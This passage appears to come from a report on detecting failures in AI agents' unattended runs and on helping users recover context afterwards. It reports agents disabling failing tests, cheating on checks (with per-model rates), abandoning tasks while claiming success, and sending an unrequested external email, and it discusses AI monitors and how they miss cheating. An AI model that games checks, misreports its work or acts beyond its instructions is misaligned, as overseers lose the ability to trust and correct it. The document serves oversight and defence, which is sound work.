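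Such omissions can be very common. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. They found an action that had put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failed runs. In the others, the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable, often by handing the customer over to a human, and raised no error. The proportion of such failures varies a lot between jobs and models. When GPT-4.1 handled telephone customers in a similar benchmark, 87% of the failures contained an action that made success impossible.

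### Four ways to find them

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits and rules | Values or actions, plus limits someone set beforehand | An alert naming the broken rule | Misses anything without a rule, and raises useless alerts when conditions change |
| Learned model of normal behaviour | The run, plus earlier runs that went well | A score for how unusual a step or run is | Flags harmless novelty and accepts bad habits |
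| Comparison with a plan | The plan, the log and snapshots | Steps that are missing, added or changed | Treats a bad plan as correct and a sensible change of plan as an error |
| Second AI model | The instructions and the log | A verdict with a reason | Believes a confident account, or suspects almost everything |

Rules take little effort to apply and are easy to understand. "Raise an alert if the number of active tests falls" compares only two numbers and would have caught the disabled test. Rules work especially well for permissions, which someone has usually written down already. But a limit that makes sense in one situation may be useless in another. At Texas City, crews routinely filled the tower past the level that triggered the alarm.

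A rule can also miss failed attempts at the behavior it is meant to detect. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a search for cheating that began with unusually high scores. When the researchers then read every run on the tasks where they had found cheating, they found far more, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't raised the score.

A learned model needs no rules, only examples of runs that went well. Naagarajan and Streif built one from an agent's activations, the internal numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Just before each step *t*, they read a list *hₜ* of *d* such numbers. From successful runs they calculated the mean *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* of each number, and then scored the step by its distance from normal:

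*zₜ* = ‖(*hₜ* − *μ*) / *σ*‖ / √*d*

A typical step scores about 1. The run gets the score of its most unusual step, and the detector raises an alert if that score is higher than the scores of 90% of successful runs.

In a test with 660 runs, a detector that uses the model's activations scored a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Counting the steps achieved 72%, and comparing the text of the runs only 55%. The detector did worse, at 62%, on failures in which no tool had reported an error, which are the ones a returning user is most likely to overlook. Few companies that rent a model over the internet could use this method, because they can't normally read the model's activations.

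The examples of good runs are another weak point. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that someone has to verify them and that they can become outdated as agents and tasks change. This also applies to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), which uses only successful runs to find the faulty step in a failed one. Naagarajan and Streif's detector remained useful when about 30% of its examples were really failures, but a consistent bad habit would probably do more damage than scattered failures. If the agent had switched off failing tests in most of the runs that people accepted, doing so would count as normal.

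Comparing the agent's work with a plan is better for finding omissions. If the plan includes comparing the attachments, and neither the log nor the snapshots show the agent doing so, the step is missing. This works only if the plan is good. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis of 10,000 runs that treats departure from the plan as a separate type of failure and found that a poorly specified plan did more harm than no plan. An agent may have good reason to depart from such a plan, but a detector that only compares steps would still flag it.

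A second AI model is the most flexible detector, since it can look for conflicts with an instruction that nobody turned into a rule, but its verdicts can be poor. Naagarajan and Streif used Mistral-24B, a fairly small model, to judge whether each run had succeeded, and it rated 99% of them as failures. Ranking the runs by the probability it gave for each verdict worked no better than chance. A successful run and an abandoned one can end with the same polite message, and only the database shows the difference. Naagarajan and Streif also cite Advani's broader test, in which none of five models with five kinds of prompt ranked a failed run above a successful one more than 65% of the time.

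Organisations that rely on AI reviewers check them extensively. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes using an AI monitor to label cheating in whole runs and in single actions. Researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and used examples they had found by hand to measure how much it missed. NIST, the US standards institute, reported successful cheating found by its transcript-review tool only after people had confirmed each case. Both institutes warn that they may have missed some cases, so their counts are minimums.

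### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a detector examines *N* items, which may be actions or whole runs. The base rate *π* is the share of items with a real problem. The hit rate *h* is the share of real problems that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of harmless items that trigger one. The detector then raises *πhN* real alerts and (1 − *π*)*fN* false ones, so

precision = *πh* / (*πh* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

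Suppose three of the 1,200 overnight actions matter, and the detector flags 90% of the actions that matter and 2% of those that don't. On average it raises 2.7 real alerts and 0.02 × 1,197 = 23.9 false ones. The developer gets about 27 alerts, of which about one in ten is real.

The detector is still useful, because one in ten alerts matters, compared with one in 400 entries overall. But the developer has to keep reading after eight or nine false alarms in a row. For half the alerts to be real at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.23%, or about one false alarm per 440 harmless actions. Because harmless actions are so numerous, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching the remaining 10% of problems would.

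The same calculation works for whole runs. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public tracker that includes how often agents cheat, such as by passing a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the two highest rates in the table below. The other columns show the results for 1,000 runs of each model if a hypothetical detector flagged 90% of the runs with cheating and 5% of the runs without it.

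| Model | Cheating rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision | Cheating missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 7 | 50 | 13% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 37 | 48 | 43% | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 458 | 25 | 95% | 51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 565 | 19 | 97% | 63 |

The detector is the same in every row, but an alert about the most honest agent is probably false, while one about the least honest is almost certainly real. The detector also misses the most cheating in the bottom row, so high precision doesn't justify being less careful. If a company replaces its agent with a more honest one, a larger share of its alerts will be false, even though the detector works as well as before.

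Gray Swan's rates come from 25 test scenarios and don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Many ordinary tasks offer no easy way to cheat, which would lower the rate. But Gray Swan argues that agents come across such opportunities many times a day. If each long run offered 20 independent opportunities and the agent took each with a probability of 0.8%, it would cheat at least once in 15% of runs.

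Naagarajan and Streif calculated similar figures for their own detector. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. These figures imply it would catch a little over 60% of failures.

A second check on the alerts can remove many false alarms. If another detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate examined only the alerts about GPT-6.2 Astra, precision would rise from 13% to about 72%, but the share of cheating caught would fall from 90% to 81%. These figures hold only if the two detectors' mistakes are independent. Two AI models that read the same misleading log may well make the same mistake, so it would be better to combine a model's verdict with a comparison of snapshots.

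### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alert. If *p* is the probability that an event is a real problem, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of checking a false alarm, an alert is worthwhile when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm takes the developer one minute to check and a missed problem takes two hours to repair, an anomaly is worth flagging when the chance that it is a real problem is above 1/121, or about 0.8%. Alerts would be worth raising even if 99 out of 100 were false alarms. The threshold should be lower for an email than for an edit to a file, because an email can't be unsent.

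The developer might also have a stricter detector, with 70% hits and 0.2% false alarms. It would raise only four or five alerts, nearly half of them real, but would miss an average of 0.9 of the three problems instead of 0.3. At one minute per false alarm, checking false alarms takes 24 minutes with the sensitive detector and about two and a half with the strict one. The sensitive detector is therefore the better choice if missing a problem is worse than losing 36 minutes.

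All of this assumes that people check every alert. In an experiment published in 1995, James Bliss and colleagues interrupted people doing a demanding task with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants responded at roughly the rate that the alarms were genuine, for example to about a quarter of them when a quarter were genuine. The rest tended to respond to all the alarms or none.

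This could reverse the choice between the two detectors. A developer who checked a random one in ten of the sensitive detector's alerts would find, on average, 0.3 of the three problems. With the strict detector, a developer who checked nearly half the alerts would find about one problem. Users don't choose at random, and an alert with clear evidence may take seconds to judge. But a designer who ignores how people respond to false alarms will set the threshold too low.

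False alarms can do more harm than misses. In a 2007 experiment, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley gave people an imperfect warning system while they did another task. Frequent misses mainly made people check the raw data more often when there was no warning. Frequent false alarms made them respond less to warnings and trust the system less when it was silent. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. Some overrides were justified, so these figures don't measure mistakes, but they show that dismissing alerts can become routine.

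Frequent false alarms don't always have this effect. In a 2009 study, Wickens and colleagues examined several hundred collision warnings from live operations at US air traffic control centres. Nearly half of the warnings were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no less likely to respond. They could see the aircraft converging on their screens, so they understood why the system had warned them even when the warning was false. An agent's user needs to see the reason for an alert just as quickly.

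A common rule of thumb, also from work by Wickens and Dixon, is that a warning system less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. This rule is easy to misapply to agents because reliability in these studies usually means the share of all cases the system gets right. By that measure, the sensitive overnight detector is 98% reliable, even though nine in ten of its alerts are false.

### Alarm floods

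A single fault in a plant can set off many alarms within minutes. If a pump stops, the flow falls, a tank overfills and a temperature rises, and each change triggers its own alarm. At the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales in 1994, the two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. Most of the alarms were consequences of a disturbance that had begun hours earlier, and they made its cause harder to find. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) lists nuisance alarms among the distractions that can make operators miss an alarm that matters.

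Two widely used documents suggest limits: EEMUA 191, guidance from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation.

| | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, per operator | Fewer than one alarm per 10 minutes is very likely acceptable, more than one a minute very likely unacceptable | About one per 10 minutes, or 150 a day, is very likely acceptable; about two, or 300 a day, is the most an operator can manage |
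| After a disturbance | Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes should be manageable, more than 100 is definitely excessive | More than 10 in 10 minutes is a flood, and floods should take up less than about 1% of the time |

An agent's user could exceed these limits even on a quiet morning, since reading the 27 overnight alerts within ten minutes would count as a flood. Someone with ten agents could come back to 270. The limits don't transfer directly, because a plant keeps changing while its operators read and a finished run doesn't. They are mainly a reason not to judge detectors one at a time. Ten detectors that each raise three alerts may all look reasonable to their designers, but together they raise 30.

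ISA-18.2 also restricts the word "alarm" to conditions that require a timely response from the operator. By this definition, the email to the supplier belongs among the alerts, while the 50-minute copy belongs in the log. The standard suggests giving about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, since a high priority means little if most alarms have it. Plants also suppress alarms with a known cause, such as the low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has deliberately stopped. An agent interface could likewise suppress the alerts for forty failed connections caused by one expired password.

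### A spacecraft that signalled its own urgency

NASA tried a more radical way to reduce the load on people with Deep Space 1, a probe it launched in October 1998 to test new technology. Operators on the ground normally download a spacecraft's measurements at regular intervals and inspect them, which takes staff and time on large antennas. In the beacon experiment, software on board judged the probe's condition and chose one of four radio tones:

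| Tone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working and nobody needs to make contact |
| Interesting | Something worth knowing has happened, make contact when convenient |
| Important | Make contact within a certain time, or the condition may worsen or data may be lost |
| Urgent | The spacecraft cannot recover alone and needs help at once |

A tone carries very little information, so smaller antennas can detect it. The tone categories describe what people on the ground should do and how soon, rather than what has failed. If an expected tone doesn't arrive, operators have to assume that something is wrong with the radio or the beacon software.

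The software prepared a summary for when people made contact. The summary included detailed measurements from around each anomaly, along with related readings, and only occasional samples from the rest of the period. To detect anomalies, the software used both fixed limits and limits learned from earlier data. The learned limits changed with the spacecraft's activity, because a temperature that is normal during a long engine burn may be alarming at rest. Fixed limits alone would have had to be wide enough for every activity, or they would have raised false alarms during some of them.

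Deep Space 1 tested the technique alongside normal operations, so the test showed that the tones and summaries worked but not how safely a team could have relied on them alone. NASA's New Horizons probe later sent a weekly tone while hibernating on its way to Pluto.

An agent could send one of four such messages to a user's phone at 07:00, but it would then be judging its own condition. An agent that wrongly declares a job complete, as many did in Smyth and colleagues' tests, would presumably choose "nominal" just as confidently. It would be safer to have a separate program choose the message from the snapshots and failed checks, and for the user to treat a missing message as a reason to check on the agent.

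### Finding where a run went wrong

A user who knows that a run failed still has to find where it went wrong. Suppose an edit at 03:05 changes how the billing service rounds part-refunds, a test fails at 03:31, and the agent switches the test off at 03:40. A detector may flag the switched-off test, but the user needs to find the edit that caused the failure.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. For its benchmark, Who&When, three experts labelled the decisive error in 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The labelling took 84 hours in total, nearly half an hour per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time,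 but no method found the exact step of the error more than 14.2% of the time.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find and classify every error in a run. The 148 runs contained 841 errors, almost six per run, including invented tool results, repeated calls and drift from the goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, scored 11% for identifying both the location and type of error correctly.

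Scores have risen since then, but they depend heavily on which runs are tested. Naagarajan and Streif list a best published accuracy of 52% on the part of Who&When with automatically generated systems, and 28% on the part with a hand-built one. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to compare the wording of a run's steps and pick the most likely error. It found the exact step in 90.9% of failures in Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, but in only 27.1% in another benchmark, TraceElephant.

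The failures in Who&When Pro are artificial. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run if it then failed. This gives a reliable label, but inserted errors may have recognisable wording. The runs are also shorter, with an average of about 6 entries to choose from, compared with 27 in TraceElephant. Duan and colleagues also had nearly thirty times as many Who&When Pro runs to train on. The lower result, on TraceElephant, is therefore a better guide to failures that arise naturally.

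Errors are also hard to locate in long runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, had people label 1,140 failed runs. The decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and more than 100 steps before the end in over a quarter of the runs. Using the same small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method they tested found the exact step 13.2% of the time, and their own method found it 24.1% of the time.

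A method can score well without analyzing the run. On three sets of customer-service failures, Naagarajan and Streif were right 67% to 96% of the time by always naming the last step. When the agent had simply given up, the label marked where it did so, usually at the end. When they counted only failures with a decisive error that they could confirm by replaying the run, always naming the last step did hardly better than chance.

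Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid labels altogether. They used 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, where agents had to pay compensation for late deliveries or handle product recalls. An AI model reads the whole run, knows that it failed, and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the shop to its state just before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. They do the same with the agent's original action. The score is

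repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Subtracting the second rate matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without any help. In one run, an agent had paid several refunds and then sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 models tested replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five without the change. A diagnosis that is off by one step can make matters worse. Another model changed the refund one step before the email, and the agent failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times out of five when it repeated its original refund.

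The best model, Grok 4.7, improved the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and the weakest improved it by 32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking means little. Some of the Claude models might have done better with more reasoning, since Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points when the researchers let it reason for longer. There were five runs that no model could repair. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 17.1 points lower when it had to intervene at the last step than when it could choose the step, so always choosing the last step doesn't work here.

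These results are much more encouraging than the 14% from 2025, but they measure something different. A run may offer several places for a successful repair. *ReplayRCA* counts any of them as correct, while a labelled benchmark usually has one correct answer. For example, changing a refund at step 40 may fix a run that went wrong when the agent skipped the refund policy at step 5. That may be enough to repair last night's work, but preventing the same failure in later runs requires knowing the original cause.

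The conditions were also favourable. The models were told that the run had failed, which a returning user often doesn't know. The researchers could restore the simulated shop exactly, but the developer can't take back the supplier's email. Two thirds of the failures came from the same small agent. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same runs twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. An interface should therefore present a diagnosis as a place to start looking, and could repeat the diagnosis several times to check whether the answers agree.

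### Showing alerts to the user

A ranked list partly avoids the threshold problem, because users can start at the top and stop when they run out of time. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using detectors like theirs to rank runs for human review, not to replace it. The ranking should reflect the possible damage as well as the probability of a problem, for the same reasons that apply to choosing events for a summary. Naagarajan and Streif also want alerts to stay in the permanent record. Otherwise someone could use the detector to find failed runs and quietly discard them.

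Grouping alerts by cause shortens the list and helps the developer find where a repair is needed. The rounding change, the failed test and the disabled test would become one item with three entries. Software often gets causes wrong, so the developer should be able to open the group and see each alert. A wrongly grouped alert is easy to miss, particularly if it is the only serious one among many trivial ones.

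Each alert also needs its evidence, preferably as a comparison between what someone expected and what happened. "Suspicious activity, risk 0.83" gives the developer nothing to check. For the overnight run, the list might look like this:

| Alert | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Email sent outside the company, cannot be undone | Entry 604. The instructions don't mention contacting the supplier |
| Part-refunds may be wrong (3 related alerts) | Entry 774 changes the rounding, entry 802 shows the test failing, entry 811 switches it off. Tests active: 214 before, 213 after |
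| Job not finished | The plan includes shutting down the old database. It is still running |
| Not checked | Invoice attachments, and six files too large for the detector to read |

The last row should appear even when there are no alerts, so that the developer doesn't mistake an empty list for a clean result.

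## Restoring context with change lists, timelines, replay and reminders

A person who has read a good summary and an accurate list of alerts may still not be ready to resume the work. While they were away, the system changed without their seeing it, and they forgot some of what they had been trying to do. Either problem can occur alone. A developer may remember the plan but not know what an agent did overnight, while a programmer back from holiday may find the code unchanged but not remember why they were editing it.

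St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, divide recovery from an interruption into four stages. People may prepare before they leave, for example by writing a note. When they return, they retrieve their goals, detect what has changed, and then work out what the changes mean and how to respond. Most earlier research had focused on goals, using tasks that did not change during the interruption, such as programming a video recorder. St. John and Smallman thought designers had neglected change detection because they assumed people could do it unaided.

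### Why people miss changes

In a typical laboratory test, a picture alternates with a copy in which one prominent object is different, with a brief blank screen between them. Viewers take surprisingly long to find the difference, even though it is obvious once they have seen it. Psychologists call this change blindness. Without the blank screen, the change would cause a flicker that draws the eye to it. The blank hides the flicker, so viewers have to compare what they see with their memory of the earlier picture, which holds much less detail than they believe. Someone who leaves a room and comes back also has to rely on memory to notice what changed.

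Moving displays are even harder to catch up on. If 50 similar aircraft have all moved while the viewer was away, the viewer must first work out which symbol on the map is which aircraft.

People also overestimate how well they notice changes. *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, by Smallman and St. John, describes an experiment in which participants watched a simulated airspace and reported the most threatening changes, both while watching and after a minute of mental arithmetic. Participants who had only a map of the current situation correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. Their confidence that they could do the task dropped by 26% after they tried it.

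This overconfidence affects design because people who trust themselves to notice changes see little need for a list of them. An agent's user is worse off than these participants, who had at least seen the map before the interruption. The developer in the overnight run may never have read most of the 37 files the agent changed, and would then have no memory of the earlier versions to compare them with.

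### Replay against a list of changes

An obvious remedy is to show people a fast replay of what they missed. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared replay with CHEX (Change History Explicit), a table of changes that software detects.

Thirty-five people monitored the airspace around a simulated warship, with about 50 aircraft on the map at a time. They had to report significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft coming within 50 miles, descending suddenly or turning towards the ship. Each 15-minute session had an average of 36 such changes. The screen went blank without warning five times per session, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

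Each participant used one of five displays. The replay button replayed everything on the map since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed, so a two-minute interruption took six seconds to replay. Each row of the CHEX table gave the time, the aircraft and a short description of the change. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map, along with any other changes it had made. After the participant reported a change, its row turned grey.

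| Display | Significant changes reported | Average time to report a change that occurred during an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Current map only | 60% | 23 s |
| Map with replay | 60% | 32 s |
| Map with replay that marked changed aircraft with red triangles | Almost 80% | – |
| Live map with red triangles that stayed until the participant reported the change | Few missed | – |
| CHEX | 100% | 10 s |

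The percentages come from Smallman and St. John's account of the same experiment, and the times exclude the interruption. Overall, people with CHEX reported changes 57% faster than people with only the map. People with plain replay were no better at finding changes than people with only the map, and were slower to report them. They still used replay about 30 times in each of the three sessions.

Replay is a difficult way to catch up, although it is appealing because it is familiar from video and seems to let viewers watch events as if they had been there. People miss a lot even when they watch live. According to St. John and Smallman, participants without an aid missed 30% of the significant changes that happened while they were watching, compared with up to 48% of those that happened during interruptions. Replay viewers face the same difficult task at 20 times the speed. They also can't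 watch the live situation during the replay, which in effect prolongs the interruption.

People need to understand a change as well as find it. Those who had the red triangles on the live map missed few changes, but they made more errors than any other group about what had changed. They often had to guess because the map showed only the aircraft's present state.

How a list connects to the system it describes also matters. In the earlier experiment, a fixed table of changes helped, but participants still had to match each row to a symbol on the map. With the linked table, participants identified changes in a crowded airspace 80% faster than with the map alone, and 40% faster than with circles drawn around the changed aircraft. For the overnight run, an equivalent entry for the disabled test would open the test and list everything else the agent did to the same part of the code.

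CHEX's table contained exactly the changes that participants had to report, with no omissions or false alarms, so they could nearly complete the task by working down the list. An agent's detector will not be that accurate. The experiment shows how best to present changes that the software has already identified correctly. If nine out of ten rows had been irrelevant, as in the example of the overnight alerts, CHEX's advantage would probably have been much smaller. Only about seven people used each display.

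### When replay helps

A list of changes can still leave out how a situation developed, and some decisions depend on that. Suppose a dangerous area appears on a drone's route. The drone can fly around it to the north or the south, and both ways look safe on the current map. If the area has been moving south for the past two minutes, north is the better choice, but only someone who knows the history can tell.

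*Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes. Each student left six times, for about two minutes, to look up places on an online map in another room. Some students had no replay. Others had a timeline with an icon for each event, and clicking an icon showed the simulation's map as it was at that moment, with the relevant object highlighted. A third group had the same timeline and could also play any stretch of time as an animation at about ten times normal speed.

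Students with either kind of replay detected 90% of the events that happened while they were away, compared with 75% for those without. After complicated changes, they also tended to recover faster, especially if they could only jump from event to event. Those with the animation probably lost time watching the uneventful stretches. After simple changes, students with replay tended to be slower, because they reviewed the timeline even when they could have seen what to do from the map alone.

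The study had nine people in three groups, so these results are only tendencies. Scott and colleagues call one benefit significant, better decisions in simple situations, but its p-value of 0.102 is just above their lenient threshold of 0.1. The pattern still makes sense, because replay is a poor way to discover that something happened and a better way to understand an event the user already knows about.

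The same division of labour would suit an agent. At 20 times normal speed, a recording of the 14-hour overnight run would last 42 minutes, most of it routine. A developer who already knows about the disabled test could instead jump to the code at the rounding change (03:05), the failing test (03:31) and the agent's response to it (03:40). An interface can also arrange events by something other than time. *Atlas*, for example, arranges them in a tree of decisions.

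### Event timelines

The students in this experiment found the timeline cluttered. They relied mainly on the icons for threats and targets, and used those for the drones' routine status only to fill in their reports. The MIT group therefore designed a timeline that showed only four kinds of event: attacks on a convoy, losses of drones, strikes scheduled too late to protect the convoy, and changes in communication links. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007) reports a test of this timeline with 12 people, who commanded a simulated team of drone operators and left for one minute at a time to work on puzzles.

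The timeline did not significantly affect recovery speed or decision quality. Participants with military training who faced a complex decision took an average of 36 seconds to act with the timeline and 11 seconds without it. These averages appear to come from two people with the timeline and three without, so they are weak evidence that the timeline slowed people down.

They are also weak evidence about timelines in general, because only two people clicked on this one, according to *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008). Most participants compared the map with what they remembered from before the interruption, and about half also noted the time when they left so they could look for newer messages. These strategies work reasonably well after a minute away. The timeline was also on a tablet, and participants disliked looking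 back and forth between it and the large wall displays.

A later experiment on the same platform gave a much more favourable result. In *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014) found that people recovered faster and more accurately with a timeline on a separate display. The average recovery time was 9.8 seconds with the timeline and 28.0 seconds without it. The researchers made the missions harder than before, trained participants more thoroughly and lengthened the interruptions to two minutes. They also interrupted participants with a more absorbing task, an online game of finding places from clues, to give them less chance to keep the mission in mind. This time all 24 participants used the timeline.

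The longer interruptions may explain the difference, but the researchers changed too much at once to be sure. Moving the timeline onto the main map seems to have mattered less than the earlier complaints suggested. In a follow-up with 14 people, most preferred the timeline on the map, but on average they recovered no faster.

### When an aid gets in the way

A change list can also slow people down. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) gave 62 students a busier version of the warship task. The students had to classify aircraft as hostile, uncertain or harmless, judge how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and fire missiles at them. Half of the four-minute scenarios included a 24-second interruption, during which the students answered questions about the mission.

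One group had no aid, another had a table of changes modelled on CHEX, and a third had a chart that showed each aircraft as a bar moving towards the time the aircraft would reach the ship. The researchers measured the resumption lag, which is the time from the end of an interruption to the first action.

| Aid | Resumption lag |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Table of changes | 2.57 s |
| Chart of arrival times | 2.95 s |

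The chart and the table both made students significantly slower to resume after an interruption, with no significant difference between the two aids. Students without an aid were back to their normal decision-making pace 20 to 40 seconds after an interruption, while those with an aid still tended to be slower. The chart also made students significantly worse at defending the ship, and the table tended to do so too. Students who used the table reported a higher mental load.

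Eye tracking suggests a reason. In the 40 seconds after an interruption, students spent only 5% of their time looking at the table and 7% at the chart. But students with either aid concentrated on the centre of the radar, while those without moved their eyes between parts of the screen more often. Hodgetts and colleagues think an extra display adds to a person's load even when they rarely look at it, because they have to keep deciding whether to look.

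The experiment gave the table little chance to be useful. To measure the effect of the interruption itself, the researchers made sure that no aircraft became hostile during it or in the 20 seconds before and after, so the table had little important news to show. The table also listed every change, whereas CHEX listed only significant ones. It delayed the first action by less than a second, but under conditions that removed most of its benefit. In St. John and colleagues' experiment, where people had missed important changes, CHEX saved 13 seconds per change.

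The results suggest that a change list is most useful when the person has been away long enough to forget details, the list leaves out trivial changes, and reading it doesn't compete with urgent work. A user returning to a finished run has usually been away long enough and has no urgent work waiting, but whether the list leaves out trivial changes depends on the software. Hodgetts and colleagues recommend filtering the table and putting the most important changes at the top.

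An interface can also change its layout when the user returns. For people monitoring a live system, St. John and Smallman prefer a list at the side of the screen that shows details only on request, because marks on the main display cause clutter. But they found that in a mission supervision task, it was better to show new messages on the map immediately and hide the older ones. Someone who has just returned has no more important task than catching up, so clutter is less of a problem.

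### How goals fade

People take time to resume a task even if nothing has changed. Altmann and Trafton (2002) explain this with a theory called memory for goals. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs and must remember which larger step each move is for. In the theory, every goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal at a given moment directs what the person does. The activation is

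activation = ln(*n* / √*T*)

where *n* is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and *T* is the time since they formed it. Retrieving a goal strengthens it, and it decays when the person stops thinking about it. Other goals decay too, but they compete with it, so someone who has started six other jobs may recall one of those instead.

Cues can make up for a goal's lost activation in memory. A cue is anything the person associates with the goal, such as a half-written sentence or the position of a cursor. It must be present when the person suspends the goal, so that the association can form, and again when they return.

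The decay is measurable within seconds. Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people who were solving a similar puzzle, and the longer the interruption, the more slowly they retrieved the goal. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, had students program a simulated video recorder and interrupted them with a second task for between 3 and 58 seconds. The resumption lag closely followed the curve

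lag = 1.032 + 0.189 × ln(*t*) seconds

where *t* is the length of the interruption in seconds. The lag was about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption and 1.8 seconds after one of 58 seconds. Most of this rise occurred in the first 15 to 25 seconds. This may be why an earlier study with interruptions of 30 seconds and nearly three minutes had found no effect of length.

People remain slower than usual for several actions after they resume an interrupted task. Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, measured this slowdown across 13,377 interruptions. Their 375 students played a computer game in which they sent tanks against enemy positions, and were interrupted for 30 to 45 seconds at a time to classify symbols on a radar screen. After each interruption, the game was exactly as they had left it, but they still needed about ten actions, or 15 seconds,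 to return to full speed, and lost 4 to 5 seconds in total.

Altmann and Trafton suggest that people rebuild their train of thought piece by piece, and each piece they recall helps them to find the next. If *a* is the strength of the link between neighbouring pieces, the time for action number *p* after the interruption is

time(*p*) = *F* × e^(−(*a* + *a*² + … + *a*^(*p*−1)))

For the first action, the sum is zero, so *F* is the time that action takes. In the last third of the experiment, the average *F* was 3.84 seconds and *a* was 0.504. With these values, the first four actions take 3.8, 2.3, 1.8 and 1.6 seconds, and later ones approach 1.4.

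The students also had a warning of 0.3 to 4.3 seconds before each interruption. Four extra seconds of warning reduced the first response time by only about one second, so preparing for such a short break wasn't worth the time. Being able to see the game during the warning made no significant difference.

Goals seem to matter less when the task keeps changing. *On the Nature of Interruptions in Complex Dynamic Tasks* describes an experiment with students in simulated air traffic control, in which rehearsing goals was not an important factor in recovery. The students may have been delayed mainly because they had to take in a changed scene, much as drivers need several seconds to work out where the other cars are. Hodgetts and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their warship task, arguing that people build a new picture of the situation instead of retrieving the old one.

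### From one minute to a night

None of the interruptions in these experiments lasted as long as three minutes. Monk and colleagues explicitly draw no conclusions beyond one minute. We can still put longer times into the activation formula to see what it implies, as long as we remember that this goes far beyond its tests. Suppose the developer retrieves the goal of the database move 30 times while setting up the run and then stops thinking about it. With *T* in seconds, the activation falls like this:

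| Time since forming the goal | Activation |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.35 |
| 15 minutes | 0.00 |
| 1 hour | −0.69 |
| 8 hours | −1.73 |
| 14 hours | −2.01 |

Between one minute and eight hours, the goal's activation drops by ½ ln(480), or about 3.1, whatever the value of *n*. Half of that drop happens in the first 22 minutes. For the goal to be as active after eight hours as after one minute, the developer would have to retrieve it about 22 times as often. If the formula holds, users need reminders almost as much after a lunch break as after going home for the day.

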